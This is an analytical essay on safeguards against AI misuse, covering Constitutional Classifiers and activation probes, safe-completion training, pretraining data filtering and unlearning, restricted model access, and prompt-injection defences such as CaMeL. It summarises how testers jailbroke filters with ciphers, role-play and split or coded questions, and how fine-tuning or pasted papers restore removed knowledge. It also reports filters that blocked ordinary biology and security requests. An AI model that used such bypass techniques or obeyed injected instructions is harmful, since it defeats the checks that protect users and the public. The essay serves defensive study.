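The value of this depends on whether the defender notices the new route before the attacker has recovered the cost of finding it. McCoy and colleagues found that closing accounts "here and there" raised sellers' costs, but that putting them out of business took persistent action against each programme. The first person to find a new route may also sell it to others.

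Levchenko and colleagues proposed that US card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to a list of banks serving spam sellers. They thought a modest number of test purchases would keep the list up to date, and that each new entry would take effect faster than a seller could open another account.

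## Filters that judge the content and not the trick

Someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon can ask a model for them in many ways, but the model has to produce the instructions for any of them to work. When the attacker's goal is mostly text, the harmful answer is therefore an obvious candidate for a step that different attacks share. It is also a convenient one, because the developer can check the answer before the user sees it.

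Harmful content can be hard to recognise. An encoded answer is nearly as useful as a plain one to somebody who can decode it, but a filter may not flag it. The filter also has to let through many legitimate answers about chemistry, biology and computer security. The best-documented attempt to solve both problems is Anthropic's, published in January 2025 and substantially redesigned a year later.

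### From a written list to a working filter

The 2025 version of *Constitutional Classifiers* starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the filter should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include buying and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed categories include school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. Anthropic's researchers found the allowed list essential for limiting how many harmless requests the filter refused.

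A version of Claude with no safety training then writes questions and answers in every category. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material to make it more varied. The researchers use the results, plus ordinary harmless text, to train two language models, one as the input filter and one as the output filter.

The output filter has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see the text as it is produced. After each token (a word or part of a word), the filter estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the filter stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more innocent conversations. The researchers also checked whether the filter reacted too late, and in 10,000 attempted jailbreaks they found 117 answers that had revealed something harmful before the filter stopped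 them.

To cover a new kind of harm, the developer writes a new list and repeats the process. The developer doesn't need to know in advance how attackers will phrase their requests, although knowing this helps a good deal.

### The first results

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No single jailbreak got Claude to answer all ten questions, even when the researchers accepted answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict to release.

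An improved version refused far fewer requests. Without filters, Claude blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, and with them it blocked more than 95%. The filters increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

These attempts came from a fixed list, so a public demonstration in February 2025 was a better test. According to Anthropic's post on *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the seventh day, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals.

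The demonstration made things easier for attackers in two ways. They could see immediately from an automated check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as attacks came in.

A filter that sometimes fails can still do a lot of good if the attacker needs many answers. Anthropic's researchers illustrate this with a project in which every step has to succeed. They assume that a fully detailed answer gives the attacker a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives 50%. The most successful tester of the prototype got full detail on six questions out of ten. If an attacker did equally well and got half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step would be

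0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

For a project with ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from 60% (0.95 to the tenth power) to 7%. For a goal that takes only one answer, it falls from 95% to 77%, which is hardly any protection. The researchers stress that the model is only illustrative. It probably overstates the protection against long projects, because a real attacker who fails at a step can ask more questions and try again.

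### Reading the answer with the question

By January 2026, attackers had exposed two weaknesses in the design. Some split a harmful question into pieces, scattered them through a long harmless text and had Claude reassemble them, so the input filter missed the question. Others had Claude disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question. The output filter checked the answer without the question, so a harmful answer might look like ordinary advice about food flavourings.

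The new version of *Constitutional Classifiers* replaces the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Against the old pair, testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Each took 27 hours to find on average. Against the exchange classifier, they found only one, and it took 100 hours. However, the exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the old pair, because a larger model had to read every answer.

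To reduce computation, the researchers screened exchanges in two stages. A small filter reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. The small filter never blocks anything itself, so many false alarms are acceptable. It passed on about 10% of traffic. Two-stage screening and newer, more efficient models together cut the computation to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier needed.

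The largest saving came from probes, which use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it calculates to represent the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Training also smooths the score over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word doesn't trigger the probe.

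Probes add almost no computation because they reuse activations the model has to calculate anyway. For a medium-sized open-weight model, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate filter would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker has less control over a model's internal activity than over what it writes. This makes sense because a model that answers a coded question has to work out what the question means, so the meaning should leave some trace in its activations even if it never appears in the text.

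In published tests on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe did nearly as well as a filter built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. But those exchanges came from people attacking other filters, and someone trying to deceive the probe might do better. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

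The final version screens all traffic with a probe and sends about 5.5% of it to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate filter's. The table compares it with the earlier designs, again counting a vulnerability as serious if it worked on at least six of the eight questions.

| Design | Computation (old pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused |
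|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

### How much better is the new version?

Anthropic's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in computation, but that compares the final version with the computationally heavy exchange classifier. The final version uses about 29 times less computation than the old pair of filters. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

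The fall in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%. When the researchers rebuilt the original design to compare it with the newer ones, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version, and no attack got it to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one serious vulnerability. At the old pair's rate, we would expect between three and four in that many queries, and one or none would turn up by chance about 12% of the time. The final version's results are therefore encouraging but not conclusive. There is better evidence that it helps to read questions and answers together, as all three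 newer designs do. Testers found eight serious vulnerabilities across the three in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate.

People who enter a bounty programme may not be the strongest attackers, either. According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a 2026 automated attack that took months to develop but then defeated the original classifiers for about $330 in queries. The paper recommends that developers monitor patterns across many requests.

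### Known tricks in the training data

The constitution describes only content, but the training data contains many jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers rewrote many of the synthetic prompts in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and had it generate new attacks, which they added to the data.

This helps the filter learn that a harmful question is still harmful when somebody translates it, scrambles it or puts it in a story. The researchers disguised harmless examples as well as harmful ones, because the filter might otherwise have learned to treat the disguise itself as the warning sign. In their experiments, adding more kinds of disguise generally made the filters better at stopping attacks.

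One part of the 2025 system was explicitly technique-based. The researchers trained the input filter to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable to anyone who had not seen the question. Two friends inventing a secret language for a game could trigger it. The rule was there because the output filter could not evaluate answers written in such a code.

So even the leading example of a goal-based safeguard depends partly on known techniques. It does generalise, since the 2025 tests included thousands of attempts with disguises absent from the training data. But an attacker who invents a strange enough disguise can still reach the goal, as the winner of the public demonstration did. The developer then has to patch the filter by adding that disguise to the training data. Unlike an ordinary patch, this can teach the filter to recognise every forbidden subject in the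 new disguise.

Other companies use similar layers. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips that surveys how developers screen traffic, reports that Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks. For biological misuse of GPT-5, OpenAI uses a fast filter that checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the answer. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic filter can learn to recognise biology without examples of jailbreaks, but it must also recognise biology that users have disguised.

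### Teaching the model to judge its own answer

A developer can also build this idea into the model's training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier OpenAI models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse. The researchers show how fragile this was by comparing two requests to o3, one of those models, for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. o3 fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly more suggestive.

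Safe-completion training scores the answer instead of the request. It gives each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the model with

*r* = *h* × *s*

OpenAI's policy allows only a broad overview in reply to questions about how car thieves work. With invented scores, the training might treat three possible answers like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
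|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for stealing a particular car | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| An overview of common methods and how owners can guard against them | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

An unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little, so the model does best by giving as much help as the policy allows. The wording of the request still matters, because the policy requires the model to refuse anyone who openly states a harmful purpose, even if the information is harmless.

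Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. GPT-5's answers were safe more often, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and by 10 points on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the researchers trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained with safe-completions was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about equally safe on the rest.

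The gains in biology mainly benefited honest users. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the smaller safe-completion model was no safer than its counterpart, but its safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. However, GPT-5's failures were less severe than o3's. Of its biology answers that broke the policy, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

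None of this shows how well the method works against a determined attacker, because the main set of prompts came from everyday use. The Reuters reporters' phishing emails suggest one limit, because a polite plea changed GPT-5's answer even though it already had this training. Judging the output could not have settled whether to write the emails, because nothing in them was harmful in itself.

### Strong protection for a few goals

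Content filters protect only against the goals a developer has chosen to cover. In his December 2025 talk, Davies reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse. Jailbreaking the same model for other kinds of harm took about 10 minutes.

Davies calls time a rough measure, and he did not name the model. Still, a thirtyfold difference within one model is hard to explain by the model's capability. He attributes it to the developer's investment in particular safeguards, such as separate filters. He also found that models with higher scores on a difficult science test were only slightly harder to jailbreak. His team had broken every model it tested, so even where jailbreaking took 5 hours, the safeguards only delayed it.

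Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how a developer makes these choices. The model's filters at launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity filters should block. These filters don't cover cheating at games, stealing from cryptocurrency wallets, or fraud and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has separate filters for some of these activities and does not consider others harmful.

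Protection is uneven even for the goals a filter covers. SC Media reported in June 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had needed only a few hours to jailbreak Fable 5 into answering single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, its testers could also get the model to take several harmful steps using tools, but not to complete a long attack. The Institute warned that it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of test in a short time, so these figures are not comparable with its results for other models.

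The written list also determines how many harmless requests the filter blocks. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic judged that the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company later rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Most of the requests blocked earlier were therefore ones that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later.

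Patients and students gained most from the change. The filter still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design, and Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. The fifth premise, that blocking the shared step does little harm to legitimate users, is true here for someone asking about a blood test but not for someone developing a drug.

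Better wording can't entirely stop these filters from blocking legitimate requests. Anthropic notes that security professionals break into systems, steal passwords and write exploits as part of authorised tests, and that a criminal doing the same things differs only in who they are and whether they have permission. The text of a request doesn't reliably show either. Anthropic said it would block these requests for all Fable 5 users until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

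## Removing or withholding the dangerous capability

A content filter leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model, so anyone who gets past the filter can use all of it. If the model had never learned how to make a nerve agent, even a perfect jailbreak would not reveal how to make one. The attacker would have to find another model or teach this one.

Training a model to refuse has the same weakness as a filter, because the answers are still in the model. Unlearning goes further and is meant to train particular knowledge out of a finished model. Data filtering removes the relevant documents before training starts. Restricted release leaves the model unchanged and limits who may use it.

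The choice of method matters most for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new material), which easily undoes refusal training. An attacker who can only send messages to a company's server usually has far fewer options.

### Leaving facts out of the training data

Training language models from scratch is too expensive for most researchers outside the big AI companies, so there are few public tests of data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons. They measured this with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. Experts wrote the questions to track dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves.

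The filter had two stages. The first searched for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and were kept without further checks. The second stage used a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, to decide which of the remaining documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

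The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. For most of that text, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the total. They preferred to lose some harmless biology text rather than miss something harmful.

Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. To prevent such shortcuts, the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model assessed each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology.

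Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025, with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored documents with a classifier built from a written constitution, like the filters Anthropic uses on conversations. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because the model's margin over random guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, so the result is a poor guide to how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise score well.

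Choosing which documents to remove was difficult. In a trial on synthetic documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised harmful text better than the other classifiers. But when the researchers added it as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to lower that score. They suspect that the real documents were too different from the synthetic ones.

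Filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents may discard less of the harmless data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests this approach, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With the filter, a 1.8-billion-parameter model needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level in medicine. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because the models that people worry about are far larger than any in these experiments.

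It is hard to tell how much companies already filter their training data. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The durability of a removal is how much effort an attacker needs to restore the ability by the easiest method. A removal can have very low durability even if the model fails every test of dangerous knowledge at release.

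Unlearning has done badly by this measure. In the earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer could undo both unlearning and tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a model hard to retrain. (A step is one update of the model's weights.) Anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, so a method that fails after 300 steps is hardly more durable than one that fails after 30.

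O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one of the better methods, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Before retraining, the two did about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a company might do with its own harmless documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no increase in knowledge of the dangerous biology.

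Filtering also withstood much more hostile retraining. After about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden biology, the filtered models had learned some of it but still performed well below the unfiltered model. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. If each rents for $4 an hour, the computing costs less than $140, too little to deter anyone with a serious plan.

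The text to train on would cost far more. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. The researchers already had the documents, so their experiment measured only the cheaper part of the attack, the training itself. They also warn that someone might find a more effective attack than theirs.

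An attacker may not need to retrain the model if they can put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models then did well, much like the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped because it stopped the model from using the abstract well. But no defence they tried, alone or in combination, resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

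Suppose that retraining a filtered model to restore the missing knowledge costs $50,000, while finding the right paper and pasting it into the prompt takes $20 worth of time. An attacker can then undo the filtering for $20 if the paper is public, but must spend $50,000 if nobody has published the facts in a usable form. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is scattered or hard to find, although a developer's filter is also most likely to miss such knowledge.

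In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues did not think the prompt problem was very serious, because a person who can search for the paper can read it without the model. In a post from autumn 2026, lead author O'Brien argues that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that the original paper gave "a too rosy picture" (O'Brien, 2026). O'Brien's view changed because AI agents have improved. O'Brien can already program, but still gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that automate experiments. Similarly, an attacker who already has the right papers may gain a lot from a model that can work with them.

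Only one person also has to pay to restore the capability. Once someone has retrained an open-weight model, they can post the new weights online, and everyone else pays only to download and run them. A developer who wants to deter opportunists therefore has to make restoration too expensive for the most committed attacker who is willing to share the result.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces a single model with the same knowledge gaps for every user. A company that wanted to offer advanced virology only to vetted laboratories would have to train two models, which is too expensive when the models are among the largest. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, called GRAM, for providing both levels of access from one training run. The research firm AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic.

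GRAM adds a module, a small group of extra neurons, to the model for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. On a virology text, it can use all its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the training mostly changes the virology module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete. With four modules, each either present or absent, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

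In the most realistic test, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, with little effect on how the model handled general text. The removal also withstood malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. The same attack restored almost everything removed by MaxEnt, an unlearning method the researchers tested for comparison.

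GRAM may also work better than filtering when labels are poor. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, filtering missed the unlabelled virology, and the model trained on it as ordinary text. With GRAM, much of what the model learned from such text still ended up in the virology module, which was already the part best suited to predicting it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), about an earlier method of this type, calls this "absorption" and treats it as a crucial advantage because good labels are hard to get for such large collections of text.

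Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. They compared each one with an ordinary model of the same size and measured how early in its training the ordinary model had been equally good at virology. By this measure, removing virology knowledge worked better as the models grew, but the larger models were still better at virology than the smaller ones. The second result matters more to an attacker, who can't use the ordinary model and cares only about how much help the available one gives.

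Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, which is only an indirect measure of how well they would help in a laboratory. If the method works at full size, it would help the biologists whose questions Fable 5's filters still divert. A vetted laboratory could have the virology module, and anyone who jailbroke the public version would find little dangerous knowledge to extract.

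### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

Biological weapons knowledge is suited to removal from training data because it consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why their filter worked when some others had not. Two other teams had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. A model can be abusive or try to help with a crime without having learned any particular fact, so removing a small set of documents won't prevent either behavior.

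Hacking is a harder case than biology, as a recent Chinese model shows. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, but it still did better than its predecessor. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), anyone could download the weights by 5 November.

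The removal therefore lowered the model's score by only about a tenth, possibly because Moonshot started too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a large amount of further training, so it may have kept K3's hacking knowledge. Another possible reason is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's figures can't separate the two explanations, but the second would apply even if a company filtered from the start of training. The dispute over Fable 5 arose from the same overlap between hacking and ordinary programming.

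Dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry may eventually become harder to remove too. A commenter on O'Brien's summary of the 2025 research asked whether a model could rebuild the missing knowledge from general science. The model might not know what a bomb is, but somebody could ask it for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. The commenter argued that preventing this would mean removing either basic physics and chemistry or the ability to reason, and that no company would sell such a model. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* raises the same problem for removable modules, and adds that future models may keep learning after release.

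*Deep Ignorance* doesn't settle whether a model could work out the removed knowledge by reasoning, because the models it tested were small and had no training in following instructions, let alone in long chains of reasoning. Narrow facts may be hard to recover this way. People learned many of them through years of laboratory work, and even a model that reasons well may be unable to predict how an experiment would turn out. But it might rule out some possibilities and leave the attacker with fewer experiments to do. Removal probably becomes less durable as models get better at reasoning, even if nobody retrains them.

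Removal is therefore most plausible for goals that depend on specialist facts with few honest users, such as enhancing a pathogen or producing a nerve agent. Even then, it will probably make an attack slower and more expensive, not impossible. It is implausible for phishing, propaganda and most hacking, because these require general skill in writing or programming. Specialised code, such as the software that controls industrial equipment, may fall in between.

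### Letting only some people use a capable model

When a developer can't remove a skill without ruining the model, it can limit who uses the model. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient and gave access to only a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public but kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners.

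Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the US government, approved biology researchers and members of Project Glasswing (Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure). The National Security Agency had used the earlier Mythos Preview, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*.

OpenAI chose to verify a much larger group. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the original pilot, which began with GPT-5.3-Codex, as a framework based on identity and trust. In April 2026 the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests, and announced plans to admit thousands of people. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying the people who get the most sensitive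 abilities.

Users must pass identity checks like those banks run on new customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* lists security education, defensive programming and responsible research on software flaws among the approved uses. Users who want the most permissive model must also show that they work in cyber defence.

| Version | Who can use it | Help with hacking |
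|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | Filters can block requests and pass them to a weaker model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Partners that Anthropic selects | Some safeguards lifted |
| GPT-5.5 | The public | Defensive tools, but no working exploits |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Exploits for testing known flaws |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | Fewer refusals in security work |

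OpenAI illustrates the difference with a request for code that exploits a publicly known flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declines, but offers to write a program that checks whether a system is running the vulnerable software. For a verified user, the model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

The ordinary version is quite useful to someone who maintains a small company's network, because finding and updating vulnerable software prevents many attacks. It is less useful to a defender who must prove a flaw is dangerous before an employer will pay to fix it. OpenAI says it wants to include legitimate defenders of all sizes, but an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them may find it harder to qualify than a bank does.

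Anthropic's narrower programme left out more people, and nationality became one of the reasons. Eden AI, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that the US Commerce Department reviewed Anthropic's list of partners in June 2026 and licensed those it approved. Organisations outside the United States were excluded at first. When Mythos 5 came out, it was unclear whether even the Australian government would get access, and iTnews says in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* that it asked Anthropic about this.

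Defenders without access to the model still benefit when a partner finds and repairs a flaw in software that everyone uses, but this doesn't help with flaws in programs that only they run. The partners' head start also lasts only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, and by then the excluded defenders may have had little practice with such tools.

Another weakness of identity checks is that they don't show what a user intends to do. A verified user can misuse the model, and a thief who takes over a verified account gets the same help as its owner. Companies therefore have to keep monitoring use after they grant access. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who could previously opt out, partly to detect new kinds of attack.

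Attackers can also recover part of a withheld ability from answers that seem too harmless to restrict. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted model on tasks related to chemical weapons.

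## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model does little against prompt injection, because the attacker only needs abilities that the agent must have to be useful. An assistant that can read its user's email and send replies can also leak that email to a stranger. The action itself is therefore the step that different attacks are most likely to share. Hidden instructions do serious harm only if text from an untrusted source can lead the agent to do something consequential, such as sending a message or moving money.

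### The goals behind injected text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, list three goals for someone attacking an email and calendar assistant: stealing information from the user's messages, sending messages in the user's name, and deleting or hiding messages the user needs to see. If the assistant can also use a bank account, attackers may try to make payments. These goals stay the same however the attacker words the injection. The text might be disguised as a note from the user or as part of a calendar invitation, but an attacker who wants to steal data still has to get the agent to send it somewhere.

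Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen products with weaknesses of this kind in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). They include ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Slack. He says the vendors fixed almost all of the weaknesses promptly, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. But an agent may have many such routes. Even loading an image or showing the user a link can pass data to an attacker through the web address. A vendor that closes only one route blocks one technique, and an attacker may still be able to steal the data through another.

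### An assistant that reads and sends email

Suppose an attacker wants to steal a user's private messages and can email the user's assistant as often as they like. One defence is a detector that scans incoming mail for hidden instructions. Willison says vendors often claim that such products catch 95% of attacks. If each malicious email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who adjusted the wording after each failure would probably do better, as the adaptive tests of such detectors suggest.

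Another defence is a rule that untrusted content may never determine who the assistant emails. The assistant can email any address that the user typed or already trusts, but it must ask the user before emailing any other. An attacker can't get past this rule by sending more emails or rewording them.

| What the incoming email contains | Detector | Recipient rule |
|---|---|---|
| An order to forward the inbox to a stranger | Probably blocks it | Asks the user first |
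| The same order in an unfamiliar disguise | May miss it | Asks the user first |
| A false claim that Bob has a new address | Probably misses it | Asks the user first |
| Bob's real new address | Lets it through | Asks the user first |
| A false meeting time, which the assistant passes on to Bob | Probably misses it | Lets it through |

The rule inconveniences the user when Bob really has changed his address. It also does nothing about the false meeting time, because Bob is a legitimate recipient.

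### How CaMeL enforces such a rule

To enforce the rule, the system has to track where an address came from, which a language model can't do reliably by itself. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools processes that text instead.

The 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, points out a flaw in this design. If the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in an email, hidden instructions can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the message there without having seen the injection.

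Their own system, CaMeL, also tracks where each piece of data came from. The name is short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", but "capability" here means a permission token attached to data, not a skill. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about a meeting. CaMeL handles it in five steps:

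1. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. The program gets the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. An injection might make it return the wrong one, but can't make it use a tool.
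4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it inherits the email's labels.
5. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the action against the labels. Here the policy allows the reminder to go only to a trusted recipient. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

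Fixing the plan in advance stops an injection from adding new actions, and the labels and policies restrict how it can misuse actions already in the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, or about two-thirds, planning first was enough to stop the attack because the attack needed an action that the plan would never include, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan included an action the attacker could use.

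### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel settings. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against a version of CaMeL adapted to the paper's test setup. That version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59 but let some attacks through.

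Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each one three times. They compared results with the policies on and off. The attack totals differ because some runs did not finish.

| Model | Policies | Ordinary runs completed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
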